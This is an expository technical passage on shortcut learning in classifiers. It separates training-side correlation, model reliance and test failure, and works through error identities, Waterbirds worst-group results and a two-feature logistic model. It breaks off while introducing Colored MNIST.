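# Shortcut learning and test failure: how training-side and test-side correlations each enter a model's error

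## What a shortcut is, and three claims often treated as one

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine learning model gets its training answers right by using a feature that merely accompanies the right answer. The usual example is a model that sorts photographs of cows from photographs of camels. In the training photographs, most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand, so the model can sort them fairly well by the colour of the ground. It may then label a cow on a beach as a camel.

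The program is a classifier, a function that takes an input (a photograph) and returns a label ("cow" or "camel"). A feature is any property of the input that could inform the label, such as the animal's outline or the colour of the ground. Developers collect photographs with their correct labels, called the training data, and run a procedure that adjusts the classifier's internal numbers to make its average loss on those photographs as low as possible. Loss is a measure of how wrong the classifier's answers are. This ordinary form of training is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It can use any feature that lowers the average loss, whether that feature belongs to the animal or the background.

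Developers then test the classifier on held-out data, which are photographs not used in training. Held-out data are in-distribution (ID) if they come from the same source as the training data, in the same proportions, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they come from a different source, such as another country or another hospital. Each source is called an environment. The animal's outline is a core feature because its relation to the label is the same in training and test. The ground is a shortcut feature because it predicts the label in the training data, but its relation to the label can change elsewhere. A cow on grass is an aligned example, because the shortcut predicts the true label, and a cow on sand is a conflicting one. If 90% of the cows stand on grass and 90% of the camels on sand, the agreement rate q, the share of aligned examples, is 0.9. When the two labels are equally common,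 q = (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation between ground and label on a scale from -1 to 1, so ρ is 0.8 in this example.

The famous cow-and-camel classifier is a thought experiment, and *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) presents it as one, adding a second environment. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on green pasture and 90% do in another's, the link between cows and green is strong in both countries, but its strength varies. That variation is a clue that a green background is not part of what makes an animal a cow. Developers commonly shuffle the two collections together before training, which loses the clue.

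*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows three real photographs of cows with the tags that a commercial recognition service gave them. The service tagged a cow on an alpine pasture as "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. The top five tags for one seaside picture named no animal, and the closest tag for the other seaside picture was "mammal". Three pictures are only anecdotal evidence, but the paper's main experiment used photographs of wild animals taken by automatic cameras in the American Southwest. A classifier mislabelled 19.06% of the test images from the camera locations it had trained on and 41.04% of those from new locations.

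The background may not explain the whole gap. When Beery and colleagues cropped the images to the animals, which removes most of the background, the error fell to 8.14% at familiar locations and 19.56% at new ones, still more than twice as high. A rectangular crop keeps some background, and lighting and camera angle also change with location, so the figures show that accuracy drops at new locations but not how much of the drop comes from reliance on the scenery.

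### Correlation, reliance, failure

The story of the cow on the beach contains three separate claims.

1. Correlation: in the training data, the shortcut feature predicts the label. This is a fact about a data set, and anyone can check it by counting photographs before a model exists. It can hold without reliance: a classifier that works on outlines alone will ignore the ground even if every single cow stands on grass.
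2. Reliance: the trained model's output depends on the shortcut feature, so that changing the ground from grass to sand, with the animal left as it is, changes the output. This is a fact about a model. It can hold without failure: a classifier that goes by the ground will make few errors on next year's photographs from the same pastures and deserts.
3. Failure: the model does badly on some particular held-out data because of its reliance. This is a fact about a model and a test set together. The bad result can occur without the "because": a new camera that blurs every photograph will raise the error of a classifier that never used the ground.

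The literature has cases of each separation. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy data set of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small fully connected network, in which every first-layer unit receives every pixel, learned to classify them by location. Its accuracy fell to that of random guessing when location no longer matched the object. The paper notes in passing that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, would have been kept from taking this shortcut by its design, even with the same correlation in the same training data.

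Geirhos and colleagues also describe a pneumonia classifier that did well on chest X-rays from a number of hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and its predictions relied heavily on that hospital's pneumonia rate. This reliance adds little or no error on new patients from the original hospitals. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) generalises the point using a model with one core and one shortcut feature, in which the same trained rule can be harmless in one held-out environment and fail in another.

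Sometimes all three claims hold at once. In *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026) trained a model to predict which of two optimisation algorithms would do better on a mathematical problem, given numerical descriptions of the problem. Both algorithms use only the order of the values they encounter, so stretching the scale of values without changing their order does not affect how the algorithms behave, but it changes many of the descriptions. On stretched problems, the model's R², the share of variation it accounts for, fell from 0.85 to 0.23. A model restricted to descriptions that stretching does not change scored 0.45 on both the original and the stretched problems. Because the correct answers stayed the same, the drop is evidence of reliance on the altered descriptions as well as of failure, though few data sets allow such a clear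 test.

### What "shortcut" and "spurious" mean in the literature

Researchers use "shortcut" and "spurious correlation" for different parts of this chain, often without defining them. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 287 papers to find out why researchers object to a correlation. The textbook statistical sense, a correlation that is not causal, appeared in 4% of the papers. In 44%, the objection was that the correlation does not generalise to unseen data, and in 36% that it is irrelevant to the task. Social or ethical harm was a reason in 28%, and a mismatch with what a human would use was a reason in 18%. Many papers included more than one reason.

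Geirhos and colleagues include failure in their definition of a shortcut. They sort decision rules by which data the rules solve. Some rules fail on the training data, and others solve it but fail an ID test, which is overfitting. Shortcuts solve both but fail OOD tests, and the intended solution solves all three. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) also includes failure, defining a shortcut as a learned correlation that performs well on standard benchmarks but poorly on harder tests.

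Other definitions mention the test data but not the model's performance on them. For Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, an attribute is spurious when it correlates with the label "in training but not in test data". Tanaka and colleagues put much the same idea as a pair of conditions:

- in training, $z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}}$
- in deployment, $z_{\text{spurious}} \perp y \mid z_{\text{core}}$

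Here y is the quantity to predict, and ⊥ means independence. Once the core feature is known, the spurious feature gives further information about y during training but not during deployment. Shortcut learning then means relying on the spurious feature, whatever the consequences.

The conditions are usefully precise, but they exclude some cases one would expect them to cover. Suppose the animal's outline settles the label of every training photograph. The ground then adds no information about the label, so it does not count as spurious, even if it correlates almost perfectly with the label and the trained network uses it. Or suppose the outline is an imperfect guide and the correlation reverses in deployment, so that most cows stand on sand. The ground is still informative, but in the opposite direction, so the second condition excludes what most people would call the worst case.

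Other definitions don't refer to the test data. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) informally defines a spurious correlation as a model's dependence on something in the input that "an analyst thinks shouldn't matter", which combines the model's reliance with a human judgement. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls a correlation spurious when it links the target to a feature that is irrelevant to the task, and says a shortcut appears when a model bases its decisions on that correlation. Relevance depends on what the developer wants, so the water in the background of a photograph is relevant to sorting birds by habitat but not to sorting them by anatomy. The same survey objects to the formal definition in Ye and colleagues, under which a spurious attribute must occur with more than one label. If every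 waterbird photograph carries the photographer's signature and no landbird photograph does, that definition doesn't count the signature as spurious, even though it is irrelevant to the task and predicts the label perfectly.

Causal definitions depend on what would happen to the label if someone changed the feature. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses the example of restaurant reviews in which both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with a positive label. Both correlations are spurious under the purely statistical criterion that Gardner and colleagues proposed in 2021, under which no single word should predict the label of a text. But changing "the pizza" to "the movie" in "the pizza was amazing" leaves the review positive, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" does not. Eisenstein concludes that identifying the harmful correlations takes knowledge of the subject as well as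 statistics of the data.

A correlation can be spurious in the causal sense and still be dependable. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight. Neither causes the other, since both depend on the phase of the moon, but the brightness of the night would predict the tide reasonably well for as long as the moon exists.

### Keeping failure out of the definition

If "shortcut" means a rule that fails on OOD data, then "this model relies on a shortcut, so it will fail on OOD data" is true by definition. That statement doesn't help the hospital find out whether this model will fail.

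The failure-based definition also means that no result could count against the claim that reliance on shortcuts leads to failure. If a researcher repaints the ground in a thousand photographs and the model's predicted labels change, she has shown that the model relies on the ground. But under this definition she can't call the ground a shortcut unless the model also fails an OOD test. If the model passes, the natural thing to report is that it relies on the ground and that this did no harm on that test, but the definition says that the ground is not a shortcut.

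Whether a rule counts as a shortcut also depends on which OOD test it has to fail. Bell and Wang observe that if failing on any conceivable test is enough, every correlation qualifies, because there is always some possible data distribution in which it breaks. If a rule has to fail on every test, hardly any qualify. In the star-and-moon images, stars have more white pixels than moons, so counting white pixels also works in training. A test with randomised sizes breaks the counting rule but not the location rule. Whether the location rule is a shortcut would then depend on which test set the researcher happened to make.

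People do care about shortcuts because of the failures, and there are reasons to expect trouble from non-causal features in particular. Eisenstein cites the principle of sparse mechanism shift, which holds that complex systems consist of fairly independent parts and that a change of setting disturbs only a few of them. For example, how often people praise pizza differs from place to place, while the meaning of "amazing" hardly changes. But the expectation that non-causal features cause trouble is a prediction about the world, and moonlight and tides are an exception to it. Testing it requires a term for such features that does not already imply failure.

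From here on, a shortcut feature is one that predicts the label in training and whose relation to the label can change elsewhere. Papers that use the term "spurious feature" usually mean the same thing. A feature can meet this definition even if that relation doesn't change in a given test set and no model uses the feature. Reliance is the degree to which changing the shortcut, with all else fixed, changes the model's output. A model may also encode the shortcut without relying on it, meaning that its internal representation carries a trace of the shortcut that never affects the output.

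Any claim of "failure" needs to state its standard, because three are in use: lower accuracy than on the training distribution, more errors than a rule that uses only the core feature, and more errors than chance. A model can fail by one standard and not by another. For example, a classifier that relies on the ground in an image might be right 90% of the time on the training distribution and 70% on the test distribution. If the outlines are so blurry in both that a rule based on them would be right only 65% of the time, the classifier fails by the first standard, because its accuracy drops 20 points, but not by the other two, because it still beats both the outline rule and a coin toss.

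## How the make-up of the test data turns reliance into error

Whether reliance on a shortcut causes many mistakes or few depends on how many conflicting examples the test data contain. The arithmetic is short and holds for any classifier. Suppose a share $q$ of the test examples are aligned and the rest, $1-q$, are conflicting. Write $e_a$ for the classifier's error rate on the aligned examples and $e_c$ for its error rate on the conflicting ones. Its error on the whole test set is then

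$$\text{error} = q \cdot e_a + (1-q) \cdot e_c$$

Suppose a cow-and-camel classifier relies partly on the ground, and mislabels 2% of aligned photographs and 40% of conflicting ones. In a test set of 1,000 photographs with q = 0.95, it makes 19 mistakes on the 950 aligned photographs and 20 on the 50 conflicting ones, an error of 3.9%. With q = 0.5, it makes 10 mistakes on the 500 aligned photographs and 200 on the 500 conflicting ones, an error of 21%. With q = 0.1, the error is 36.2%, although the classifier is the same in all three tests.

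Training-side correlation shapes the classifier, so it acts through $e_a$ and $e_c$. Test-side correlation acts through q, which sets the weights on those two error rates. Subtracting the error on one test set from the error on another gives the effect of a changed mix:

$$\text{error}_{\text{new}} - \text{error}_{\text{old}} = (q_{\text{old}} - q_{\text{new}}) \cdot (e_c - e_a)$$

In the example the gap $e_c - e_a$ is 38 points, so moving from q = 0.95 to q = 0.5 adds 0.45 × 38 = 17.1 points of error. The added error is the gap times the drop in q, so it is zero if either is zero. The pneumonia classifier that recognises the hospital may have a large gap, but testing it on new patients from the same hospitals does not change q and so adds no error. A classifier that uses only outlines may have no gap, in which case even a test where every cow stands on sand adds no error.

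The gap is related to reliance but isn't a measure of it. If repainting the ground lowers a classifier's confidence in "cow" from 99% to 80% but never changes the label, the classifier relies on the ground but has no gap. Cows on beaches might also stand further from the camera than cows in pastures, which would produce a gap in a classifier that ignores the ground.

### When old error rates predict a new test

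The identity is true of any single test set. Using it to predict the error on a new test set, from error rates measured on an old one, takes an assumption: only the proportions of the groups change, and the examples within each group look the same as before. Yang and colleagues build this assumption into their definition of subpopulation shift. They divide the data into groups g, usually one for each combination of label and attribute, and describe the two distributions as mixtures:

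- training: $P_{\text{src}} = \sum_g \alpha_g P_g$
- test: $P_{\text{tar}} = \sum_g \beta_g P_g$

The weights α and β can differ between the training and test data, but $P_g$, the distribution of examples within a group, is the same in both. If a new camera blurs the cows on sand, $P_g$ changes for that group and its old error rate no longer applies. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports a case where one training method's worst-group accuracy fell by about 34.7% after the minority group's own examples shifted.

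The error rate on aligned examples, $e_a$, can also change while q stays fixed. These examples consist of two groups, cows on grass and camels on sand, and a classifier may mislabel one more often than the other. Suppose it mislabels 1% of the cows on grass and 3% of the camels on sand. With equal numbers of each, $e_a$ is 2%, but if nine in ten aligned photographs show camels, it is 2.8%. The safer form of the identity gives each group its own error rate, $\sum_g \beta_g e_g$. The two-rate version is good enough when the balance of labels stays roughly fixed.

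### Three senses of held-out failure

Each of the three standards for failure compares the test error with a different number: the error on held-out data with the training mix, the error of the core rule, or the 50% error of guessing between two equally common labels. In the example, suppose the training mix has q = 0.95 and a rule based on outlines alone is wrong 15% of the time. Suppose also that outlines are equally easy to read on grass and on sand, so the 15% doesn't depend on q.

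| q in the test data | Error | Drop from training-distribution accuracy? | Worse than the core rule (15%)? | Worse than chance (50%)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3.9% | no | no | no |
| 0.8 | 9.6% | yes, 5.7 points | no | no |
| 0.5 | 21% | yes, 17.1 points | yes | no |
| 0.1 | 36.2% | yes, 32.3 points | yes | no |

At q = 0.8 the classifier has lost accuracy but still beats the outline rule, so replacing it with that rule would add 5.4 points of error. The two have equal error at about q = 0.66. The classifier can't do worse than chance on any mix, because its error is at most 40%, even when every example is conflicting. But if $e_c$ were 90%, its error at q = 0.1 would be 81.2%.

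A classifier can also be worse than the core rule without any drop in performance. If the outline rule had an error of only 3% and training had failed to find it, the classifier would already be worse than that rule at q = 0.95. A shift can even reduce the error, which falls to about 2.4% at q = 0.99. If the training-distribution error and the core rule's error are both below 50%, a result worse than chance implies the other two kinds of failure. Li derives separate conditions for the three kinds of failure in the model with one core and one shortcut feature.

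### Waterbirds

The best-known data set for studying this is Waterbirds, from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). Its images show birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds of water (ocean or a natural lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds, and the background is the shortcut. The background matches the bird for 95% of each kind in the 4,795 training images (q = 0.95) and for half of each kind in the test images (q = 0.5).

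The training data contain 3,498 landbirds on land (73% of the total) but only 56 waterbirds on land (1.2%). The formula q = (1 + ρ)/2 assumes that the two labels are equally common, but landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one, so the formula is slightly off here. It would give a training-side correlation of 0.9, while Yang and colleagues report 0.87 on a measure that equals the absolute value of the correlation for two yes-or-no variables.

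Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image network, by ordinary ERM. It classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, so training accuracy did not differ between groups. Its test accuracy averaged 97.3% but was only 60.0% on the worst of the four groups.

Sagawa and colleagues calculated the 97.3% average by measuring accuracy on each of the four groups and weighting the four figures by the groups' shares of the training data. The average therefore estimates accuracy on held-out data with the training mix (q = 0.95), rather than the share of test images that the network got right. The researchers gave half the test birds the wrong background because the data set is small, and a test set with the training mix would have contained too few waterbirds on land to measure accuracy on them. If the worst group is the waterbirds on land, its 40% error rate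 adds less than half a percentage point to the average error.

Later papers, including *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022), often keep this convention, but not all do, and the choice can change how well a method appears to perform. *DRoP* (2024) presents a method that discards more training data from the easy groups and protects the hard ones. When groups are weighted by their training proportions, the method's average accuracy on Waterbirds falls quickly as the data set shrinks, because most of the weight goes to the groups that lose the most data. The paper therefore also reports the unweighted share of test images classified correctly. An "average accuracy" on Waterbirds is hard to interpret without knowing which of the two measures was used.

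The 2019 experiments also show how little one can tell about the rare groups from the reweighted average. Sagawa and colleagues trained two more ERM models, one with a strong penalty on large network weights and one with only a single pass through the training data.

| ERM model | Average test accuracy (training mix) | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.3% | 60.0% |
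| Strong penalty on weights | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Single pass | 93.8% | 6.7% |

The averages lie within 3.5 points of each other, but worst-group accuracy varies by more than 50 points. On a test set containing only its worst group, either of the last two models would score far below chance. The background may not explain all of these errors. Waterbirds on land are conflicting examples, but they also belong to the rarer class, and a network that tends to predict "landbird" in uncertain cases would misclassify many of them on any background. Yang and colleagues therefore list the Waterbirds dataset as having both class imbalance and a spurious correlation.

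Waterbirds also offers a check on whether training-side correlation acts through the error rates. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) compares ERM on the usual version with ERM on one in which all training birds have the matching background. Worst-group accuracy fell from 64.9% on the usual version to 46.4% on the fully matched one. The error rates themselves must have changed, since accuracy within a group doesn't depend on the group's share of the test data.

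These scores are historical, and they vary even for the same method. Sagawa and colleagues got 63.7% for ERM when they searched over more training settings. Yang and colleagues reported 69.1% in 2023, *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists 74.9%, and *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) found 57.3% in a single run. The error on conflicting examples therefore depends on how one trains the model as well as on the training correlation in Waterbirds. Researchers still use the same set-up, and *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) tests ResNet-50 on Waterbirds. The figures describe an old network fine-tuned on fewer than 5,000 images and don't show how larger, newer models would do.

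### Worst-group accuracy

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any single group. It has become the standard measure because it doesn't depend on q. If one laboratory tests with q = 0.5 and another with q = 0.9, they can compare their worst-group accuracies but not their average accuracies, provided that each group has enough examples in both test sets and its examples are similar across them.

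Worst-group error is also an upper limit on the error for any mix of the groups, because the error on a mix is a weighted average of the group errors and can't exceed the largest of them. The error reaches that limit when the mix consists entirely of the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues use this to show that minimising the loss on the worst group is the same as minimising the loss on the least favourable mix. If worst-group accuracy is 60%, a developer who doesn't know what the mix will be in use can still conclude that the error will be at most 40%, as long as only the proportions of the groups change.

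However, worst-group accuracy gives only an upper limit on the error. The classifier with error rates of 2% and 40% has a worst-group accuracy of 60%, and so does one that mislabels 40% of every group. But at q = 0.95, the first mislabels 3.9% of examples and the second 40%. To calculate the expected error in use, one needs the error rate for every group and an estimate of how common each group will be.

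The make-up of the test data matters when choosing between models. Sagawa and colleagues compared ERM with group DRO, which trains the network to reduce its loss on whichever group it currently does worst on. After the wider search over settings, ERM had 97.0% average and 63.7% worst-group accuracy, and group DRO had 93.5% and 91.4%. On data with the training mix, group DRO would make more than twice as many mistakes as ERM, 6.5% against 3.0%. On data consisting mostly of waterbirds in forests, it would very probably make far fewer. Group DRO ranks first by worst-group accuracy whichever kind of data the developer expects.

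This imbalance grows as the group gets smaller. In the single run in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, giving more weight to suspected minority examples raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8% and lowered accuracy in each of the two majority groups by one to two points. If the worst group was waterbirds on land both before and after the change, its 23.5-point gain adds less than 0.3 points to average accuracy on test data with the same group proportions as the training data, while the majority groups' losses subtract about 1 to 2 points. Improvement in the other minority group might make up some of the difference.

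Worst-group accuracy also doesn't show how far a user can trust a given answer. It measures the share of waterbirds on land that the classifier recognises. A birdwatcher who sees the answer "waterbird" wants to know how often that answer is right. This is called precision, and it depends on how common the groups are. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision on the class where precision was worst, which they consider alarming for uses such as medical diagnosis.

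The guarantee covers only new mixes of the same groups, not other data sets. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared how the same training methods rank on different benchmarks. The method with the best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was second-worst on NICO++, which has photographs of 60 kinds of object in settings such as grass, water and autumn. Waterbirds did well on their criteria for a valid benchmark. By their measure, shortcuts account for much of the difficulty of Waterbirds but little of the difficulty of NICO++.

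## A two-feature model in which correlation, reliance and failure separate

A classifier's error rates on aligned and conflicting examples result from training, so explaining them requires a model of training. Li's May 2026 preprint analyses one simple enough to solve exactly.

The label Y is +1 for a cow and -1 for a camel, and the two are equally common. The classifier receives two numbers, each of which is also +1 or -1. The core coordinate Z stands for the animal's outline, and the shortcut coordinate S for the ground. S equals Y on aligned examples and -Y on conflicting ones. The classifier computes a score,

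$$w_Z Z + w_S S,$$

and answers "cow" if the score is positive and "camel" if it is negative. Training chooses the two weights, $w_Z$ and $w_S$.

Suppose for now that the outline is a perfect guide, so that Z = Y. Multiplying the score by Y gives the margin, which is positive when the answer is right and larger when the classifier is more confident. The margin is $w_Z + w_S$ on aligned examples and $w_Z - w_S$ on conflicting ones. Errors depend only on the signs of these two sums, which leaves four kinds of behaviour (ties aside):

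| Weights | What the classifier does | Error when the correlation is ρ |
|---|---|---|
| $w_Z > \lvert w_S \rvert$ | follows the core feature | 0 |
| $w_S > \lvert w_Z \rvert$ | follows the shortcut | (1 - ρ)/2 |
| $-w_S > \lvert w_Z \rvert$ | answers the opposite of the shortcut | (1 + ρ)/2 |
| $w_Z < -\lvert w_S \rvert$ | answers the opposite of the core feature | 1 |

The shortcut rule's error follows from the identity in the previous section. A classifier that always goes by the ground gets every aligned example right and every conflicting one wrong, so $e_a = 0$, $e_c = 1$ and its error is $1 - q$. Since q = (1 + ρ)/2, that equals (1 - ρ)/2. The same rule has an error of (1 - ρ_train)/2 on the training distribution and (1 - ρ_test)/2 on the test distribution, and subtracting one from the other gives the train-test gap:

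$$\text{error}_{\text{test}} - \text{error}_{\text{train}} = \frac{\rho_{\text{train}} - \rho_{\text{test}}}{2}$$

### A perfect core feature

When the outline is a perfect guide, every pair of weights with $w_Z > \lvert w_S \rvert$ makes no errors, so minimising the number of errors gives no reason to put weight on the ground. But training in Li's model minimises the logistic loss, $\ell(m) = \log(1 + e^{-m})$, where m is the margin, rather than the number of errors itself. This loss shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so training can still reduce it when there are no errors left.

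The average training loss is

$$L = \frac{1+\rho_{\text{train}}}{2}\,\ell(w_Z + w_S) + \frac{1-\rho_{\text{train}}}{2}\,\ell(w_Z - w_S).$$

Raising $w_S$ a little increases the margin on aligned examples and reduces it by the same amount on conflicting ones. If $w_S$ starts at zero, all examples have the same margin, $w_Z$, and a small change in margin matters equally for each of them. The effect on the loss therefore depends on how many more aligned examples there are than conflicting ones, and that excess is ρ_train. With $\sigma(t) = 1/(1 + e^{-t})$, the slope of the loss is

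$$\left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_S}\right|_{w_S = 0} = -\rho_{\text{train}}\,\sigma(-w_Z).$$

The slope is negative whenever ρ_train is positive, so training increases $w_S$, an effect called shortcut attraction. At ρ_train = 0.8, nine examples gain margin for every one that loses it. The effect weakens as the classifier predicts more confidently from the outline, with the slope going from -0.215 at $w_Z = 1$ to -0.038 at $w_Z = 3$.

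Li's first theorem puts a limit on this pull. It needs one addition, a ridge penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}(w_Z^2 + w_S^2)$ on large weights. Without it, the classifier could always lower its loss by scaling up both weights, and the loss would have no minimum. Theorem 1 then states that for any ρ_train between 0 and 1 and any positive λ, the trained weights satisfy

$$0 < w_S < w_Z.$$

The shortcut always gets some weight, and always less than the core feature. The proof replaces the two weights by the two margins, $u = w_Z + w_S$ and $v = w_Z - w_S$. The penalty becomes $\frac{\lambda}{4}(u^2 + v^2)$, and the quantity to minimise splits into two separate channels:

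$$\left[\frac{1+\rho_{\text{train}}}{2}\,\ell(u) + \frac{\lambda}{4}u^2\right] + \left[\frac{1-\rho_{\text{train}}}{2}\,\ell(v) + \frac{\lambda}{4}v^2\right]$$

The objective in each channel slopes downwards at zero, so both margins end up positive. The loss counts for more in the u channel because aligned examples are more common, while the penalty is the same in both, so u ends up larger than v. The shortcut weight, (u − v)/2, is therefore positive, and the core weight is larger than it by v.

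For example, ρ_train = 0.8 and λ = 0.1 give $w_Z$ of about 1.36 and $w_S$ of about 0.69. The margin is 2.05 on aligned examples and 0.67 on conflicting ones, so the classifier gives the true label a probability of 89% when the ground matches the animal and 66% when it doesn't. The classifier relies on the ground, because changing the ground changes the output. But the predicted label never changes, so the classifier makes no errors in any environment, including one where every cow stands on sand.

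A test that measures loss as well as accuracy can still detect some damage. In an environment with ρ_test = -0.8, this classifier's average loss is 0.38, up from 0.15 on the training distribution. Reliance also depends on the penalty λ, which the developer chooses. With the same training data, the ratio of shortcut weight to core weight is 0.29 at λ = 0.01, 0.50 at λ = 0.1 and 0.74 at λ = 1.

### A noisy core feature

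Outlines seldom predict labels perfectly, so Li's second version of the model lets the outline Z sometimes disagree with the label, with a core reliability γ that is the same in every environment. The outline matches the label on a share (1 + γ)/2 of examples, the ground matches it on a share (1 + ρ)/2, and their errors are independent. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) had already studied this distribution in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* under the name "two-bit environments". Their examples include cases on both sides of the threshold that Li proves.

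Take γ = 0.55 and ρ_train = 0.80, so that the outline is right on 77.5% of training examples and the ground on 90%.

| | Share of training examples |
|---|---|
| Both features right | 69.75% |
| Only the outline right | 7.75% |
| Only the ground right | 20.25% |
| Both wrong | 2.25% |

When the two features agree, a classifier with a positive sum of weights gives the answer they share. Classifiers of this kind can differ only on the 28% of examples where the features disagree. The ground is right and the outline wrong on 20.25% of all examples, and the reverse is true on 7.75%. A classifier that always follows the ground has a training error of 10%, compared with 22.5% for one that always follows the outline.

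The logistic loss leads to the same decision. Only the examples on which the features disagree contribute to the loss in the v channel, where $v = w_Z - w_S$. At v = 0 the slope of that channel is half the share of examples on which only the shortcut is right, minus half the share on which only the core feature is right. The difference between those two shares equals the difference between the two features' overall accuracies, (ρ_train - γ)/2, so the slope is

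$$\frac{\rho_{\text{train}} - \gamma}{4}.$$

If ρ_train is greater than γ, the slope is positive and the minimum lies at a negative v, so $w_S$ is larger than $w_Z$. If ρ_train is smaller than γ, the opposite holds. Li also explains this without calculus. When ρ_train exceeds γ, swapping the weights in any pair that favours the core feature lowers the loss and leaves the ridge penalty unchanged, so no such pair can be optimal.

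It follows that when ρ_train > γ, the trained classifier gives the shortcut's answer on every input (Theorem 2, the shortcut-rule transition). In the example, with λ = 0.1, the weights are about 0.60 on the outline and 1.13 on the ground. The classifier still uses the outline, in that a mismatched outline lowers its confidence, but the outline never decides the label.

No rule based on these two features makes fewer errors on the training distribution than the shortcut rule, so training hasn't malfunctioned. A developer who dislikes the result wants something other than low error on that distribution.

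The weights change smoothly as ρ_train passes γ, but the predictions change abruptly. With γ = 0.55, moving ρ_train from just below 0.55 to just above it reverses the predicted label on every example where outline and ground disagree, which is about 35% of examples. The training error is 22.5% on either side, so a developer could not detect the change from average accuracy.

Below the threshold, a model can rely on the shortcut without making extra errors, even when the core feature is noisy. In an example from Kamath and colleagues, the core feature is right 90% of the time (γ = 0.8), and the shortcut's correlation is 0.6 in one training environment and 0.5 in the other. ERM's predictor uses both features, but its prediction always matches the core feature when the two disagree. In a test environment where the shortcut's correlation is -0.8, the predictor's error is still 10%, but its squared-error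 loss doubles from 0.15 to roughly 0.3. The example uses squared error and no ridge penalty, so the pattern does not depend on Li's choice of loss.

### The same classifier in three test environments

Theorem 2 also has a test-side half. In a new environment, the trained classifier is wrong on a share (1 - ρ_test)/2 of examples, because it follows the shortcut, and the core rule is wrong on a share (1 - γ)/2. The difference is

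$$\text{error}_{\text{shortcut}} - \text{error}_{\text{core}} = \frac{\gamma - \rho_{\text{test}}}{2}.$$

The example with γ = 0.55 and ρ_train = 0.80 gives the following results. The core rule's error is 22.5% in every environment.

| ρ_test | Shortcut rule's error | Increase from training (10%) | Compared with the core rule | Worse than chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 15% | 5 points | 7.5 points better | no |
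| 0.30 | 35% | 25 points | 12.5 points worse | no |
| -0.30 | 65% | 55 points | 42.5 points worse | yes |

At ρ_test = 0.70 the shortcut rule is more accurate than the core rule, and forcing the classifier to ignore the ground would add 7.5 points of error. Li calls this environment a "no-failure control" because he uses "failure" only for doing worse than the core rule or worse than chance. If failure means lost accuracy, this is a mild failure, because the classifier does 5 points worse than on the training distribution.

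The shortcut rule is less accurate in testing than in training when ρ_test < ρ_train, makes more errors than the core rule when ρ_test < γ, and does worse than guessing when ρ_test < 0. A developer cannot determine from the training data whether any of these conditions holds, because all three depend on ρ_test. A later section considers how to choose a rule when ρ_test is unknown.

### Training on a limited number of examples

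The theorems describe training on unlimited data. With a small sample, the outline might happen to do better than the ground, and training could then pick the core rule even though ρ_train exceeds γ. Li bounds the chance of this for a simplified learner that picks whichever of the two rules makes fewer errors on n training examples. If Δ = ρ_train - γ is positive, this learner picks the shortcut rule with a probability of at least

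$$1 - e^{-n\Delta^2/8}.$$

To derive this, we score each example +1 if only the shortcut is wrong, -1 if only the core feature is wrong, and 0 otherwise. The expected score is -Δ/2, and the learner picks the shortcut rule when the average score is negative. The formula then follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how much an average of bounded random numbers is likely to differ from its expected value.

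In the example Δ is 0.25, and the bound guarantees a probability of at least 54% with 100 examples and 95% with 384. The bound is conservative, since a normal approximation puts the actual probability with 100 examples at about 99%. Because the bound depends on Δ², a smaller lead takes far more data to detect. At Δ = 0.05, the 95% guarantee requires about 9,600 examples.

The bound does not cover ridge-logistic training, so Li simulated it. He used 15 sample sizes between 20 and 600, drew 1,400 training sets of each size with γ = 0.55 and ρ_train = 0.80, and tested the trained classifiers at ρ_test = -0.30 and ρ_test = 0.70. The same classifiers were used in both tests, so any difference in error must come from the test environment. At ρ_test = -0.30 the average error approached the above-chance level that Theorem 2 predicts, and at 0.70 it stayed below the core rule's 22.5%. The simulation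 checks the algebra and shows that the effect doesn't need enormous samples. It is not evidence about real data, because the simulated data come from the two-feature model.

### Colored MNIST

Colored MNIST, a data set that Arjovsky and colleagues built, can be used to compare the formulas with a neural network trained on images. They started from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and labelled each image by whether its digit was 0 to 4 or 5 to 9. They then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the digit agrees with the final label 75% of the time and γ is 0.5. Last, they coloured each image red or green according to its final label, except that 20% of images in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment got the opposite colour. The correlations between colour and label are therefore 0.6, 0.8 and -0.8.

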